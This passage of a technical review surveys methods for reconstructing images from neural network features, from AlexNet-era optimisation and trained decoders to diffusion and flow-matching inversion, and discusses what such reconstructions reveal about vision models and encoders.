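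Rathjens and colleagues attribute the difference to where each method has to fill in missing information. A decoder trained end to end can fill a gap with grey, which keeps the pixel error low, whereas a module in the middle of the chain has to fill it with features. As in the derivation above, each module returns the average features of the stage below, and the next module treats this average as if it came from a single image. If the features do not determine whether a bus is red or blue, the average of the features for the two colours may still decode to a bus of one definite colour.

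The chain's output is therefore no longer an estimate of the expected preimage, and it is less clear what it does estimate. From DETR's third stage onwards, the modules' pixel error exceeds that of the dataset's average image, a greyish picture without structure. A decoder trained end to end could always output that picture, so the chaining contributes to the error, along with the information DETR discards. Rathjens and colleagues note that the modules' images still show recognisable objects, which the average image does not. They suggest that the modules give more informative pictures because they follow the network's own stages more closely, but say the size of this effect is unclear.

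### From an average to samples

Dosovitskiy and Brox wanted to estimate p(x | φ), the whole distribution of natural images given the features, but they could not compute it directly, so they estimated its average. A generative model can draw samples from an approximation of this distribution. For the pixel that is black in half of the photographs and white in the other half, a good generative model returns black half of the time and white the other half, never grey.

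Samples look sharper than averages but have a higher pixel error. If x is the original photograph and x′ is an independent sample from p(x | φ), their variances add up:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert x - x' \rVert^2 \mid \varphi\big] = 2\, \mathbb{E}\big[\lVert x - m \rVert^2 \mid \varphi\big]$$

In the example, the expected squared error is 0.5 for a sample and 0.25 for grey. Even a perfect generative model would have twice the squared error of a perfect average, so researchers judge samples mainly by other measures, such as how natural they look and whether the network responds to them as it does to the original.

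Much of the recent work on such models comes from privacy research. In split inference, a phone or camera runs the first layers of a network and sends the features to a server, which runs the rest. An attacker who can reconstruct the photograph from the features defeats the purpose of keeping it on the device. *DIA Diffusion based Inverse Network Attack on Collaborative Inference* (2024) says that earlier attacks relied on convolutional decoders, which worked less well as networks became deeper, and argues that inverting deeper networks takes a model with generative abilities. It uses a diffusion model, as does *Unlocking Visual Secrets* (2025), to improve inversion.

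Researchers train a diffusion model by adding random noise to photographs and teaching the model to predict that noise. To generate an image, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time until a clean picture remains. Different starting noise gives a different picture. Many diffusion models, including Stable Diffusion, work on a compressed version of the image, called a latent, which a separate autoencoder turns back into pixels.

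### FeatInv

*FeatInv* (Neukirch, Vielhaben and Strodthoff, 2025) adapts MiniSD, a version of the diffusion model Stable Diffusion that produces images 256 pixels wide. It keeps MiniSD's weights frozen and attaches a ControlNet, a set of trainable copies of the model's blocks. The copies receive the features as an extra input, and their outputs are added to those of the frozen blocks. The layers that connect the copies to the frozen blocks start with all their weights at zero, so the combined model at first behaves exactly like MiniSD and gradually learns to follow the features.

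The features come from the last feature map before the classifier averages over positions. For ResNet50, a convolutional classifier with 50 layers, this is a 7 by 7 grid with 2,048 channels. Neukirch and colleagues enlarge the grid to 32 by 32 by interpolation, and a shallow convolutional network converts its channels to the 320 that the diffusion model, MiniSD, uses. MiniSD also takes a text prompt, and they always use the same one, for a high-quality image with no subject specified. They trained on ImageNet for three epochs, which took 45 to 60 hours on two graphics processors for each classifier.

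They aimed for a natural-looking image with features like those of the original, rather than an exact copy. To test this, they reconstructed ten validation photographs from each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes and fed the results back into the classifier. The top-1 match is the share of reconstructions for which the classifier's most probable class is the same as for the original photograph. The top-5 match only requires that class to be among the five most probable for the reconstruction. Cosine similarity compares the directions of the original and reconstructed features at each grid position, and is 1 for a perfect match. FID measures how much a set of generated images differs statistically from a set of real ones, and is lower for more natural images.

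| Classifier | Features | Top-1 match | Top-5 match | Median cosine similarity | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | full grid | 63% | 87% | 0.40 | 12.32 |
| ConvNeXt | full grid | 76% | 94% | 0.61 | 7.14 |
| SwinV2 | full grid | 81% | 95% | 0.57 | 11.56 |
| ResNet50 | pooled | 22% | 47% | 0.09 | 26.37 |
| ConvNeXt | pooled | 18% | 42% | 0.18 | 31.01 |
| SwinV2 | pooled | 23% | 47% | 0.14 | 36.21 |

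ConvNeXt is a newer convolutional network, and SwinV2 is a transformer. These results come from the first version of the paper, dated May 2025. Neukirch and colleagues extended the work for journal publication in a version dated January 2026.

The cosine similarities are lower than one might expect from the matching classes. For two vectors of equal length, a similarity of 0.61 means that the squared distance between them is 78% of their squared length. Mahendran and Vedaldi's search reaches a much smaller relative distance on AlexNet, though the networks and layers differ. FeatInv learns the connection between features and images only from its training pairs, and never checks during sampling whether the features match.

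The top-1 match is also hard to interpret on its own. Neukirch and colleagues used MiniSD to generate images from class names alone, and ResNet50 assigned 68% of them to the intended class, ConvNeXt 71% and SwinV2 72%. The class name is therefore enough to score close to FeatInv, and slightly better for ResNet50. The reconstructions themselves are better evidence that FeatInv uses more than the class. Those from ConvNeXt and SwinV2 reproduce the layout, colours and many small details of the original photographs, while those from ResNet50 mostly get the layout right but are less accurate in colour and texture.

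Pooled features are the averages of each channel over the grid. Neukirch and colleagues conclude from the low scores in the lower half of the table that pooling is too coarse for studying what a model represents. That seems right for the position of objects, but it cannot explain the low top-1 match of about 20%. All three classifiers compute their logits from pooled features, so these must contain everything that determines the predicted class, and the diffusion model failed to use some of that information.

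FeatInv also needs a new ControlNet for every network and layer. The 10,000 reconstructions took about 12 hours per classifier on one graphics processor, or a little over 4 seconds each. Sampling from a diffusion model is therefore about as slow as optimisation was in 2015, although on much faster hardware.

### Flow matching

FeatInv starts from noise unrelated to the features, so the diffusion model has to create the whole image. *Conditioning Source and Velocity*, from November 2026, also uses the features to choose the starting point. Its method has two stages, both of which work with latents.

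The first stage predicts a Gaussian distribution from the features. One network learns the mean μ(φ) with squared error, so by the derivation above it estimates the average latent of all images with those features. A second network learns how far, and in what pattern, the actual latents spread around this mean. It describes the spread with a matrix A, and a starting point is

$$z_0 = \mu(\varphi) + A\,\varepsilon$$

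where ε is standard random noise. Most entries of A are fixed at zero, and the rest link each position only to itself and to others in a 5-by-5 window around it. This keeps the matrix small but lets neighbouring values vary together, which matters because an uncertain edge affects several neighbouring positions at once.

The second stage carries z₀ to the latent of a plausible image by flow matching. In training, one draws a straight line from z₀ to z₁, the latent of the real photograph, and picks a random point on it:

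$$z_t = (1 - t)\,z_0 + t\,z_1$$

A network v learns to predict the direction of travel from that point by minimising

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert v(z_t, t; \varphi) - (z_1 - z_0) \rVert^2$$

Many lines pass through the same point, so squared error again produces an average, this time of directions. To generate an image, the method follows these directions in small steps, recalculating them at each step. In the example of the black or white pixel, the Gaussian is centred on grey and its draws are lighter or darker shades. The flow carries the darker shades to black and the lighter ones to white. If the method took the whole distance in a single step from z₀, it would end at grey, because the average direction at the start points to the average image.

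*Conditioning Source and Velocity* compares average images made in a single step with samples made using the usual 20 evaluations of the network, both from ConvNeXt features. The single-step images had higher pixel accuracy, with a PSNR of 21.87 compared with 20.78 (higher is better), but they were about twice as far from the original photograph in ConvNeXt's features, at a cosine distance of 0.105 compared with 0.052.

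The velocity network starts from the weights of Stable Diffusion 2.1, and the whole method was trained on 68,410 ImageNet photographs, 512 pixels wide. The experiments cover two classifiers, ConvNeXt and Swin, as well as DINOv3, which learned from images without labels, and SigLIP 2 and PE-Spatial, which learned from images with text. The table compares the results with those of FeatInv and FIA-Flow. FIA-Flow, from *What Your Features Reveal* (2026), also uses flow matching but starts from a single predicted point without noise. LPIPS uses another network's features to estimate how different two images look to people, and lower is better. CLIP agreement is the share of reconstructions that CLIP puts in the same class as the original.

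| Network | LPIPS, new method | LPIPS, FIA-Flow | LPIPS, FeatInv | CLIP agreement, new method | CLIP agreement, FIA-Flow | CLIP agreement, FeatInv |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt | 0.171 | 0.186 | 0.346 | 80.6% | 79.1% | 72.4% |
| Swin | 0.159 | 0.168 | 0.301 | 81.4% | 80.4% | 75.1% |
| DINOv3 | 0.193 | 0.207 | 0.375 | 79.7% | 77.4% | 72.0% |
| SigLIP 2 | 0.197 | 0.199 | 0.391 | 79.3% | 78.2% | 70.7% |
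| PE-Spatial | 0.154 | 0.163 | 0.306 | 81.2% | 80.7% | 75.3% |

The figures for FIA-Flow use five steps, which gave its best LPIPS. The new method leads on both measures and on FID for all five networks, but its lead over FIA-Flow is small, and on Swin, FIA-Flow's images matched the original features more closely than the new method's. FeatInv's images resemble the originals much less, as measured by LPIPS, but they had the highest scores on MUSIQ, which rates the quality of an image without comparing it to the original. The comparison may be somewhat unfair to FeatInv, because all the methods were retrained on the same 68,410 photographs, while Neukirch and colleagues had used the whole ImageNet training set of about 1.3 million.

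In further tests on ConvNeXt, the full method reached an LPIPS of 0.171. Starting from unrelated noise gave 0.197, and starting from the predicted mean without noise gave 0.262. Adding the same amount of noise everywhere to the predicted mean gave 0.175, so most of the benefit comes from starting near the mean with some randomness, and the predicted pattern of uncertainty adds only a little. Leaving the features out of the second stage raised LPIPS to 0.212.

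A single sharp sample doesn't show which details the features determine, because it has crisp detail everywhere, whereas an average is blurred where the features leave the image uncertain. When heavy JPEG compression removed information from ConvNeXt's features, the new method's PSNR fell from 20.78 to 16.78, so its pictures matched the photographs much less well. They still looked fairly natural, with an FID that rose to 10.28, not far above FeatInv's 8.74 on the uncompressed features. Finding out which details are reliable requires drawing several samples for the same features and seeing what stays the same. The first stage of the new method also gives a map of the predicted uncertainty at each position.

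Optimisation, trained decoders and generative models therefore give different kinds of answer for the same features:

| Method | What it returns | What it needs | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimisation | One image whose features nearly match | The network's gradients and a new search for each photograph | Simple penalties, such as one on rough pixels, describe natural images well enough |
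| Trained decoder | An estimate of the average of all images with those features | Many pairs of images and features, and training for each layer | The training photographs are typical of the images to be inverted |
| Generative model | One sample from the images that could have produced the features | Pairs of images and features, usually a large pretrained image model, and often several steps per image | The model has learned a realistic distribution of images and follows the features closely |

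## What have the reconstructed images shown about hidden layers?

If a reconstruction contains a detail that the image prior could not have supplied, the layer must have retained information about it. A missing detail is weaker evidence, because the layer may have discarded it or the method may have failed to recover it. The earliest results concern AlexNet and are now mostly of historical interest. Researchers have since inverted vision transformers and the image encoders of vision-language models, and some of these retain far more of the photograph than AlexNet's upper layers do.

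### AlexNet's convolutional layers

Mahendran and Vedaldi inverted each layer of their AlexNet-type network by optimisation. Reconstructions from the first few layers recovered almost the whole photograph. Those from the later convolutional layers still looked like photographs but became fuzzier with depth. They also inverted the features of an abstract pattern that belongs to none of ImageNet's classes, and found distinctive parts of it in the reconstructions from even the deepest layers. The network therefore retains a good deal of visual information that doesn't correspond to any class it has learned.

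Images reconstructed from only the central 5 by 5 positions of a layer can show how much of the original image a unit depends on. A value in conv3 can depend on a square 99 pixels wide, and neighbouring values are centred 16 pixels apart, so the whole block can depend on a square 99 + 4 × 16 = 163 pixels wide. At conv5 the square covers the entire image. The penalties flatten any region that does not affect the chosen values, leaving structure only in the regions that do. In some layers the area with structure was much smaller than the theoretical square, though pixels further out may still have had an effect too weak to outweigh the penalties.

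AlexNet's channels form two groups that exchange no information until after the norm2 layer, because its designers split the network between two graphics processors. When Mahendran and Vedaldi reconstructed images from one group at a time, the images from one showed mainly colour, and those from the other showed sharper edges and differences in brightness. This difference arose in training rather than by design. The reconstructions show that the two groups retain different information, but not how much the later layers rely on either.

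### Colour and position in the fully connected layers

Images optimised to match the 4,096 values of fc6 or fc7 contained parts similar to those in the photograph, but in a different arrangement. For a photograph of a flamingo, the images reconstructed from relu7 and fc8 showed several copies of the bird or its parts, at different positions and sizes. Reconstructions from different starting points also differed more at deeper layers. All these images had nearly the same features as the original, so changing the number and arrangement of the parts must have little effect on the features of these layers. Mahendran and Vedaldi concluded that the network captures only a sketch of the objects, which is evidently enough for classification.

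Dosovitskiy and Brox, using trained decoders, concluded instead that the upper layers keep much more information about colour and pose than one might expect from a network trained only to name objects. The pixel error roughly doubled between conv5 and fc6, and the images from fc7 and fc8 were blurry. But these images still had the right colours, with large objects in roughly the right places, even when the decoder received only the 1,000 logits.

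A decoder could get many colours right from what things usually look like, as Dosovitskiy and Brox's decoder for HOG did with grass and sky. To test whether their decoder for fc8 was relying only on typical colours, they made green and blue versions of a photograph of a red apple. The decoder recovered the colour precisely. Apples are not usually blue, so the logits in fc8 must have contained information about the colour.

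In Mahendran and Vedaldi's images from the same layers, the original colours and positions had disappeared, probably because the two methods have different objectives. If turning the apple from red to green moved its fc8 features by 3% of the typical distance between two photographs, the search could easily stop at an apple of the wrong colour, since its average final error at fc8 was 8.5% with its preferred settings. A decoder trained on more than a million photographs can learn that this small shift indicates green, because a signal's usefulness for predicting pixels does not depend on its size. The decoder also averages over photographs, whereas the search allows any sufficiently smooth image, including many with colours that no photograph would have.

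The two results are compatible. Colour can be recovered from fc8, but it contributes little to the distance between features, so an image can match the features closely and still have the wrong colours.

However, the search's wrong colours followed a pattern, with large green regions in many of its images. Mahendran and Vedaldi attribute these regions to the network, because their penalties treat all three colour channels alike. The green remained when they weakened the penalty on differences between neighbouring pixels. It also appeared in reconstructions of ten further photographs that contained no green patches, and in reconstructions from a network trained to recognise places. A green area in one of these reconstructions is therefore not evidence that the photograph was green there.

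### An on/off code, and the cost of learning to classify

Dosovitskiy and Brox also examined how fc6 stores the information that their decoder recovers. They replaced every non-zero activation with the same positive number, chosen to keep the length of the feature vector unchanged, so that only the pattern of which units were on remained. The reconstructions from fc7 got hardly any worse, and those from fc6 were affected even less. Virtually everything the decoder could recover from fc6 was therefore in this on/off pattern, though the exact values might still contain finer details that the decoder never learned to use.

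Setting a random half of the activations to zero damaged the reconstructions more, even in the layers where AlexNet had been trained with dropout, which does the same thing. Dosovitskiy and Brox also tried removing half of the active units and then reducing the rest to on or off. Reconstructions from fc6 and fc7 became much worse when the removed half was random, but only slightly worse when it was the weakest half. Dosovitskiy and Brox suggest that the size of an activation indicates how important the unit is, although its exact value adds little to the reconstruction.

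The layers also behaved differently when Dosovitskiy and Brox blended the features of two photographs. Blending conv5 features produced one picture laid over the other, while blending fc6 features made one picture gradually change shape into the other. This fits the view that conv5 stores information by position and fc6 does so much less. However, some of the smoothness of the fc6 change may come from the decoder, since it produced fairly realistic images even from random fc6 features.

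Dosovitskiy and Brox trained an autoencoder for comparison, with the same 4,096 units in fc6. Its images from the fully connected layers were also blurry, but far less so. The number of units therefore explains only part of the blur, and Dosovitskiy and Brox attribute the rest to training for classification. The autoencoder also did not develop the on/off code, and its reconstructions deteriorated sharply when its features were disturbed. Dosovitskiy and Brox therefore link the code to the combination of classification and dropout.

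Rathjens and colleagues found a similar conflict in two transformers, the object detector DETR and a plain vision transformer (ViT). They trained each network further, both on its original task and on reconstructing the input. Giving reconstruction more weight made the reconstructed images sharper but made the networks worse at detecting or classifying objects. Networks thus seem to discard detail partly as a result of learning the task well.

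### What transformers keep

In their main experiments, Rathjens and colleagues left the networks unchanged and trained separate modules to invert them. DETR begins with a convolutional backbone, ResNet-50. A transformer encoder processes the backbone's features, a decoder gathers information about individual objects, and a prediction head outputs their classes and bounding boxes. The ViT turns image patches into tokens in a single linear step, then passes them through an encoder.

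The ViT's reconstructions remained close to the photograph, with a mean squared error of 0.009 after the encoder. DETR's were already blurred after the backbone, at 0.019, and the error grew to 0.046 after the encoder and 0.094 after the decoder. The photographs came from different datasets, so the comparison between the networks is only approximate. The ViT can also retain more detail, because its 196 patch tokens of 768 values make 150,528 numbers, as many as its input. DETR's encoder represents a 640 by 480 image with 300 tokens of 256 values, or one number for every twelve in the input.

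To study colour, Rathjens and colleagues recoloured individual objects in photographs from COCO, a dataset that marks the outline of each object. The new colours remained visible throughout the ViT. In DETR they were visible after the backbone, faded after the encoder and had practically disappeared after the decoder. A green stop sign and a blue bus both appeared red in the reconstructions, and a giraffe recoloured grey appeared yellow.

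The reconstructed images suggest that DETR's later stages retain little about an object's actual colour. They provide weaker support for Rathjens and colleagues' broader conclusion that DETR converts objects into prototypes. The yellow in the reconstruction was not in the altered photograph, so it must have come from training. But DETR and the inverse modules were both trained on photographs, and either could have supplied it.

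If DETR discards colour, recolouring should not affect its performance much. Rathjens and colleagues tested this by recolouring entire images. DETR detected objects as well as before, while the ViT's classification accuracy fell. The networks' outputs thus support what the reconstructions suggested, though the difference in tasks may also contribute to the gap. The ViT's ImageNet classes include many similar ones, such as bird species, that differ partly in colour, whereas DETR's roughly 90 COCO categories are broader.

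Shapes also changed in images reconstructed from the output of DETR's decoder. A person appeared taller and with a lowered hand, sunflowers became a generic green plant, and a horse faced the other way. A man wearing a tie appeared in a suit. Bollards and a picture frame, which DETR had not detected, were missing. The lost poses and objects again suggest what DETR discards, while the added suit may come from what the inverse modules learned about ties.

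Rathjens and colleagues used the same method to trace detection errors. A bicycle and some potted plants that DETR missed were clear in the photographs, faded in the reconstructions from the backbone and encoder, and disappeared in those from the decoder. Some objects that DETR wrongly reported, such as a second fire hydrant, looked more like the reported class in reconstructions from later stages. An analysis of 200 randomly chosen errors also supported both patterns. The fading suggests where the information was lost, but it could have other causes, including errors that accumulate along the chain of inverse modules.

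Rathjens and colleagues also tested whether each token keeps information about its own part of the image, by replacing a random 20% of the tokens with noise. In the ViT, the noise appeared in exactly the corresponding patches of the reconstruction, even when they inserted it before the encoder. In DETR, those patches showed plausible content instead. The inverse backbone could have added this content, so they trained another version that reconstructs each patch from only one token. When they inserted the noise before the encoder, the damaged patches were still almost indistinguishable from the others, which means that the encoder had spread information between tokens.

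The result for the ViT suggested that its patch tokens exchange little information that matters. To test this, Rathjens and colleagues switched off attention between patch tokens, so that only the class token could gather information from them, and trained the network further. It reached about 69% accuracy on ImageNet, whereas the original had scored 84% on images reconstructed from its first stage. The exchange between patches therefore does matter, though the network does surprisingly well without it.

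DETR and the ViT differ in training data, task and architecture. DeiT III, which has the ViT's architecture but was trained on a much smaller dataset, preserved detail as the ViT did. DETR still lost detail and shifted towards typical shapes and colours when Rathjens and colleagues trained it to classify ImageNet photographs. When they removed all but the lowest two blocks of its convolutional backbone, its reconstructions kept much more of the original colour and shape, although its accuracy fell by about 15%. The researchers conclude that the backbone is a major cause of the difference, but not necessarily the only one. Removing the upper blocks of a ResNet also leaves a finer grid, which may account for some of the improvement.

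Shu's method works backwards from the original photograph without searching for an image. Shu also finds, across many convolutional networks and transformers, that the progression from layer to layer depends on the architecture. The description of AlexNet, with photographic detail in the lower layers and rearranged parts at the top, therefore does not apply to image networks in general.

### Comparing image encoders

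Many systems now use a pretrained image encoder, often without changing its weights. Researchers can compare such encoders by training the same kind of decoder on each one's features. *Image Reconstruction as a Tool for Feature Analysis* (Allakhverdov, Tarasov and colleagues, 2025) used this method to compare SigLIP and SigLIP2, two encoders with the same architecture. SigLIP learned only to match images with their captions. SigLIP2 also learned to write captions, to predict hidden parts of an image's representation, and to give consistent features for different views of an image.

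Allakhverdov and colleagues trained the decoders on 115,000 COCO photographs, using squared error as the loss, for input images 224, 256, 384 and 512 pixels wide. They scored each reconstruction by the cosine similarity between its CLIP features and those of the original, then repeated the scoring with SigLIP2 features. SigLIP2's reconstructions scored higher at every width under both measures. The largest p-value in their tests on 1,000 images was 2.2 × 10⁻⁴, so chance is a very unlikely explanation. The p-values do not show how large the advantage was, and the scores may miss visible details that CLIP and SigLIP2 features do not capture.

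They attribute the difference to the training objectives. This is plausible, but the comparison was not perfectly controlled, because SigLIP learned from English text and SigLIP2 learned from text in many languages.

Larger inputs also gave better reconstructions, even though the number of feature values per pixel stayed the same. A patch of 16 by 16 pixels has 768 colour values, and each token also has 768 values, whatever the size of the image.

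*Feature Inversion as a Lens on Vision Encoders*, published in March 2026 by the same team, ranks several CLIP-type encoders along with SigLIP, the segmentation network SAM, and InternViT, an encoder built for vision-language models. It reports consistent gains from image-centred training and from higher resolution, but these two influences are hard to separate across such different models. In the 2025 comparison, SAM took images 1,024 pixels wide and produced 4,096 tokens, while the CLIP encoders took images 224 pixels wide and produced 196. SigLIP and SigLIP2 provide better evidence about training because they were tested on images of equal width.

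An encoder whose features give better reconstructions can still be worse at recognising things. *Diffusion Transformers with Representation Autoencoders* (2025) compares decoders trained on several frozen encoders. Reconstructions from MAE, which was trained to fill in hidden patches of images, had an FID of 0.16, compared with 0.49 for DINOv2 and 0.53 for SigLIP2 (lower is better). But a linear classifier trained on the features reached 68.0% accuracy on ImageNet with MAE and 79.1% with SigLIP2.

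FID can also make the reconstructions seem more faithful than they are, because it does not compare each image with its original. *DecQ* (2026) lists similar FIDs for the original representation autoencoder (0.69) and Stable Diffusion's autoencoder (0.61). But their PSNRs, which measure pixel accuracy, are 19.13 and 26.90, so the representation autoencoder's squared error is about six times as large.

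The encoder's earlier layers still contain some of the missing detail. The *DecQ* method leaves the encoder frozen and adds trained components that collect information from its intermediate layers, which raises the PSNR to 22.76. *Improved Baselines with Representation Autoencoders* (2026) also reports better reconstructions from combining an encoder's last several layers. Like AlexNet, modern encoders gradually lose fine detail with depth, so inverting only the final layer can underestimate what the whole encoder contains.

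### Colour as a linear operation on features

Allakhverdov and colleagues also asked how the features represent colour. They took 1,024 photographs, swapped the red and blue channels in each, and computed the encoder's features before and after the swap. They then looked for a single matrix Q that would turn each original token f into the corresponding token f* of the altered image:

$$\min_Q \sum_j \lVert Q f_j - f_j^* \rVert_2^2, \qquad Q^\top Q = I, \quad Q^2 = I$$

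The condition QᵀQ = I makes Q orthogonal, so it preserves lengths and angles, as a rotation does. The condition Q² = I means that applying Q twice restores the original features, just as swapping red and blue twice restores the original image. A matrix that meets both conditions leaves some directions in feature space unchanged and reverses the others.

They applied Q to the features of new photographs and passed the result to the decoder, which had not been trained on features changed by Q. The resulting images had red and blue swapped and looked almost the same as reconstructions of photographs whose red and blue channels they had swapped directly. When they fitted a matrix without either condition, it still mostly preserved or reversed directions, so the conditions had not caused this pattern.

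Another matrix reduced the strength of blue by a tenth, and applying it repeatedly made the blue fade further. Another added colour to the features of black-and-white photographs, and the colours were accurate for skin, grass, sky and other things with predictable colours.

SigLIP2's features therefore contain colour in a form that a simple linear operation can change. Allakhverdov and colleagues observed the effect in the decoder's pictures, which does not show whether a classifier or a language model that receives the same features would respond to the change.

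### Vision-language models with and without an encoder

Vision-language models accept both images and text. Most pass an image through a separate encoder before the language model receives it, but some turn image patches into tokens with little more than a linear map. Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Vision Encoder as a Privacy Boundary*, inverted the image tokens of both kinds of model. They made document pages containing five-character access codes, trained decoders to reconstruct the pages, and used a text recogniser to read the reconstructions. The table gives the results for 48 pages whose codes had not appeared in training.

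| Model | Separate encoder | Code located | Codes read exactly | Characters read correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma4 | no | 100% | 42 of 48 | 96% |
| Fuyu | no | 100% | 46 of 48 | 99% |
| Qwen3-VL | yes | 100% | 0 of 48 | 5% |
| InternVL | yes | 100% | 0 of 48 | 28% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | yes | 98% | 0 of 48 | 5% |

An image prior cannot supply a random code, so the tokens of Gemma4 and Fuyu must contain the shapes of the characters. In Gemma4, the resolution of the token grid mattered more than the total number of values. On a smaller set of 24 pages, reconstructions from the full 12-by-22 token grid reproduced 21 codes exactly. Two reduced versions of similar total size were also tested. Cutting each token from 3,840 values to 1,152 still gave 16 exact codes, but averaging the tokens down to a 6-by-11 grid gave none.

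Zhou and colleagues conclude that a separate encoder removes the fine detail needed to read text. Their evidence for this is weaker, because it depends on the failure of decoders trained on fewer than 200 pages. In another test, on photographs of power lines, they measured how well the edges in a reconstruction correlated with those in the original. Qwen3-VL's final image tokens scored 0.0213, while the features used to compute those tokens scored only 0.0011, no better than features in scrambled order. The earlier features must contain at least as much information about the image as the tokens computed from them, so the lower score reflects a limit of the decoder.

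## How far can the images be trusted to show what the network represents?

Every reconstruction combines content from the features with content added by the inversion method, and the two look alike in the image. Researchers have tried to separate them by changing the image prior and by inverting untrained networks. They have also tested whether other networks recognise the images, and whether synthetic images help people predict what a network will do.

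### What the image prior adds

Colour is the clearest example of a reconstruction showing something that the features do not contain. Dosovitskiy and Brox computed HOG, SIFT and local binary patterns from greyscale images, so these descriptors contain no colour. The green grass in their HOG reconstructions must therefore have come from the decoder's training photographs. Their decoders for SIFT and local binary patterns also coloured grass and trees correctly.

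It is less clear where the brightness in the reconstructions comes from. HOG normalises the strength of the edges it records, so it should not reveal how bright a region is, yet the decoder made dark regions dark. Dosovitskiy and Brox tested whether a small constant in the normalisation was letting brightness information through. They multiplied the input image by 10 and by 0.1, and the reconstruction hardly changed. They suggest instead that the decoder adds up edges over a distance. If many edges in a row go from dark to light, the far side is probably lighter. In support of this, they found that the decoder needed layers that gather information from large regions to get the brightness right. They think it also draws on what it has learned about familiar objects. If so, the features and the prior both contribute to the brightness.

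Simple penalties also shape the images. When Mahendran and Vedaldi weakened their smoothness penalty, the search still matched AlexNet's deepest features closely, but the images barely resembled natural ones. They concluded that convolutional networks have "strong non-natural confounders", meaning unrecognisable images that produce nearly the same features as a photograph. The reconstructions from AlexNet's deepest layers therefore look like photographs largely because of the penalty.

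A learned prior can add whole objects and textures. In *Generating Images with Perceptual Similarity Metrics based on Deep Networks* (2016), Dosovitskiy and Brox later trained decoders with an additional loss that rewards realistic images. Any natural-looking image that roughly fits the blurry average satisfies such a loss, so they also compared the features of the output with those of the original, which helps preserve the details that matter to a viewer.

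FeatInv, the diffusion method of Neukirch and colleagues, relies on a much stronger prior. Its guidance scale sets how strongly the text prompt influences the result. A scale of 1.75 worked best for the full grid of features. Pooled features contain less information, so the method had to rely more on the prior. They needed a scale of 8, and without strong guidance the images did not look natural. Neukirch and colleagues trained FeatInv on ImageNet photographs but also applied it to artistic images. The reconstructions had roughly the right content, but their style matched the originals less closely than it did for photographs. Either the classifier's features do not record style well or the diffusion model replaced it, and we cannot tell which from the images alone.

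One response is to use the deep image prior, which needs no training photographs. Ulyanov, Vedaldi and Lempitsky (2017), in *Deep Image Prior*, introduced this method. They adjust the weights θ of an untrained network u, with fixed noise z as its input:

$$\theta^* = \arg\min_\theta \lVert \Phi(u_\theta(z)) - \Phi_0 \rVert_2^2, \qquad x^* = u_{\theta^*}(z)$$

With enough steps, such a network can produce almost any image, including noise. It works as a prior because it reaches some images much sooner than others. Ulyanov and colleagues fitted it directly to a photograph, the same photograph with added noise, the photograph with its pixels shuffled, and pure noise. It fitted the first two much faster than the others. Stopping early therefore favours images with natural structure.

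On AlexNet, this method gave much clearer images than a smoothness penalty, especially at fc6 and fc7, where the penalty left the images noisy. Ulyanov and colleagues consider their images at least as natural in many ways as those from Dosovitskiy and Brox's trained decoders, without the decoders' bias towards their training photographs. This answers the objection about green grass, because an untrained network has not learned what colour grass usually is.

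Even an untrained prior can invent content. Ulyanov and colleagues also used theirs to fill holes in photographs. The network filled them with textures like those nearby, often convincingly, although the objective ignored the missing pixels. A repeated texture in an inverted image could likewise come from the prior rather than the features. Comparing reconstructions made with different priors is safer than relying on one, since a detail that appears under several unrelated priors probably comes from the features.

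### Untrained networks as a control

Researchers can also invert the features of an untrained network. In *A Powerful Generative Model Using Random Weights for the Deep Image Representation*, He, Wang and Hopcroft (2016) assigned random weights to the architecture of VGG-19, a classifier with 16 convolutional and three fully connected layers. They then inverted its features by optimisation, starting from white noise and using no image prior.

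Reconstructions from the random version of VGG-19 were almost photographic at every convolutional and pooling layer, and rough outlines remained visible in the first two fully connected layers. The trained version did worse, and the search rarely recovered even object outlines from its fifth pooling layer. In one comparison at a deep convolutional layer, 100 steps on the random network gave a better image than 2,000 steps on the trained one, and doubling the trained network's steps did not help.

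For each layer, He, Wang and Hopcroft sampled several sets of random weights and kept the set that best reconstructed a picture of a monkey. This selection made the results more stable, but it does not explain why random weights outperformed trained ones. Unselected random weights also gave a lower reconstruction error than trained weights in the one example where they report this comparison.

In *Randomness in Deconvolutional Networks for Visual Representation* (2017), He, Wang and colleagues repeated the comparison with trained decoders. They used VGG-16, a slightly smaller relative of VGG-19, and measured the error on 5,000 photographs each from ImageNet's training and validation sets. The error rose steeply with depth when VGG-16 had its trained weights, but slowly when the weights were random. For AlexNet's third convolutional layer, the difference in error between trained and random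 weights was very small.

A clear reconstruction is not evidence of learning, because a network with random weights, which cannot recognise anything, can also yield one. Much of the information survives because the layers are large. In this study's VGG-16, the first block of convolutional layers turns 154,587 colour values into about 3.3 million activations, and the fifth still has 115,200. When He and colleagues used random weights in both the decoder and VGG-16, the output from the first three blocks still showed the positions and outlines of objects, though not their colours, and it improved as they added channels. Convolution keeps the activations in the same arrangement as the image, so some of the picture can be recovered without training.

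These results also partly relieve the worry about priors, because the random networks gave almost photographic images without any prior, so the features alone can determine a picture in detail. For a trained network, the differences between its reconstructions and those of an untrained copy are more informative than the clarity of its early layers, because the differences are effects of training, while the clarity may only reflect the architecture. He and colleagues suggest that training for classification either discards irrelevant detail or stores it in a form that is harder to decode. The reconstruction error does not distinguish between these possibilities.

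### Many images with the same features

Even a method that added nothing of its own would have to choose among the many images that produce the same features. One of Mahendran and Vedaldi's reconstructions of the flamingo shows several copies of the bird. Someone who saw only that reconstruction could easily conclude that the network had represented a group of flamingos, but the features are compatible with a single bird as well as with several.

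In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) studied inversion without an image prior. In the study of perception, metamers are physically different stimuli that a person cannot tell apart, such as two mixtures of light that appear to be the same colour. A model metamer is, in effect, an image that produces the same activations as a photograph at a chosen layer. Feather and colleagues generated these images by starting from white noise and optimising them to match the photograph's activations, without any added penalties.

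A synthesised image counted as a metamer only if the network assigned it to the same class as the original photograph and its activations matched the photograph's far better, on three different measures, than the activations of two random photographs match each other. People then sorted the metamers and ordinary photographs into 16 categories.

People recognised fewer metamers from later layers for all ten standard classifiers in the main experiments. At the last layers they did little better than chance, which is about 6% with 16 categories, and many of the images looked like noise. The networks still classified these images the same way as the original photographs. The activations typically had correlations close to 1 with the target, and closer matches were no easier to recognise, so poor matching does not explain the poor recognition. Networks trained without labels gave similar results,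 as did two networks that recognise spoken words.

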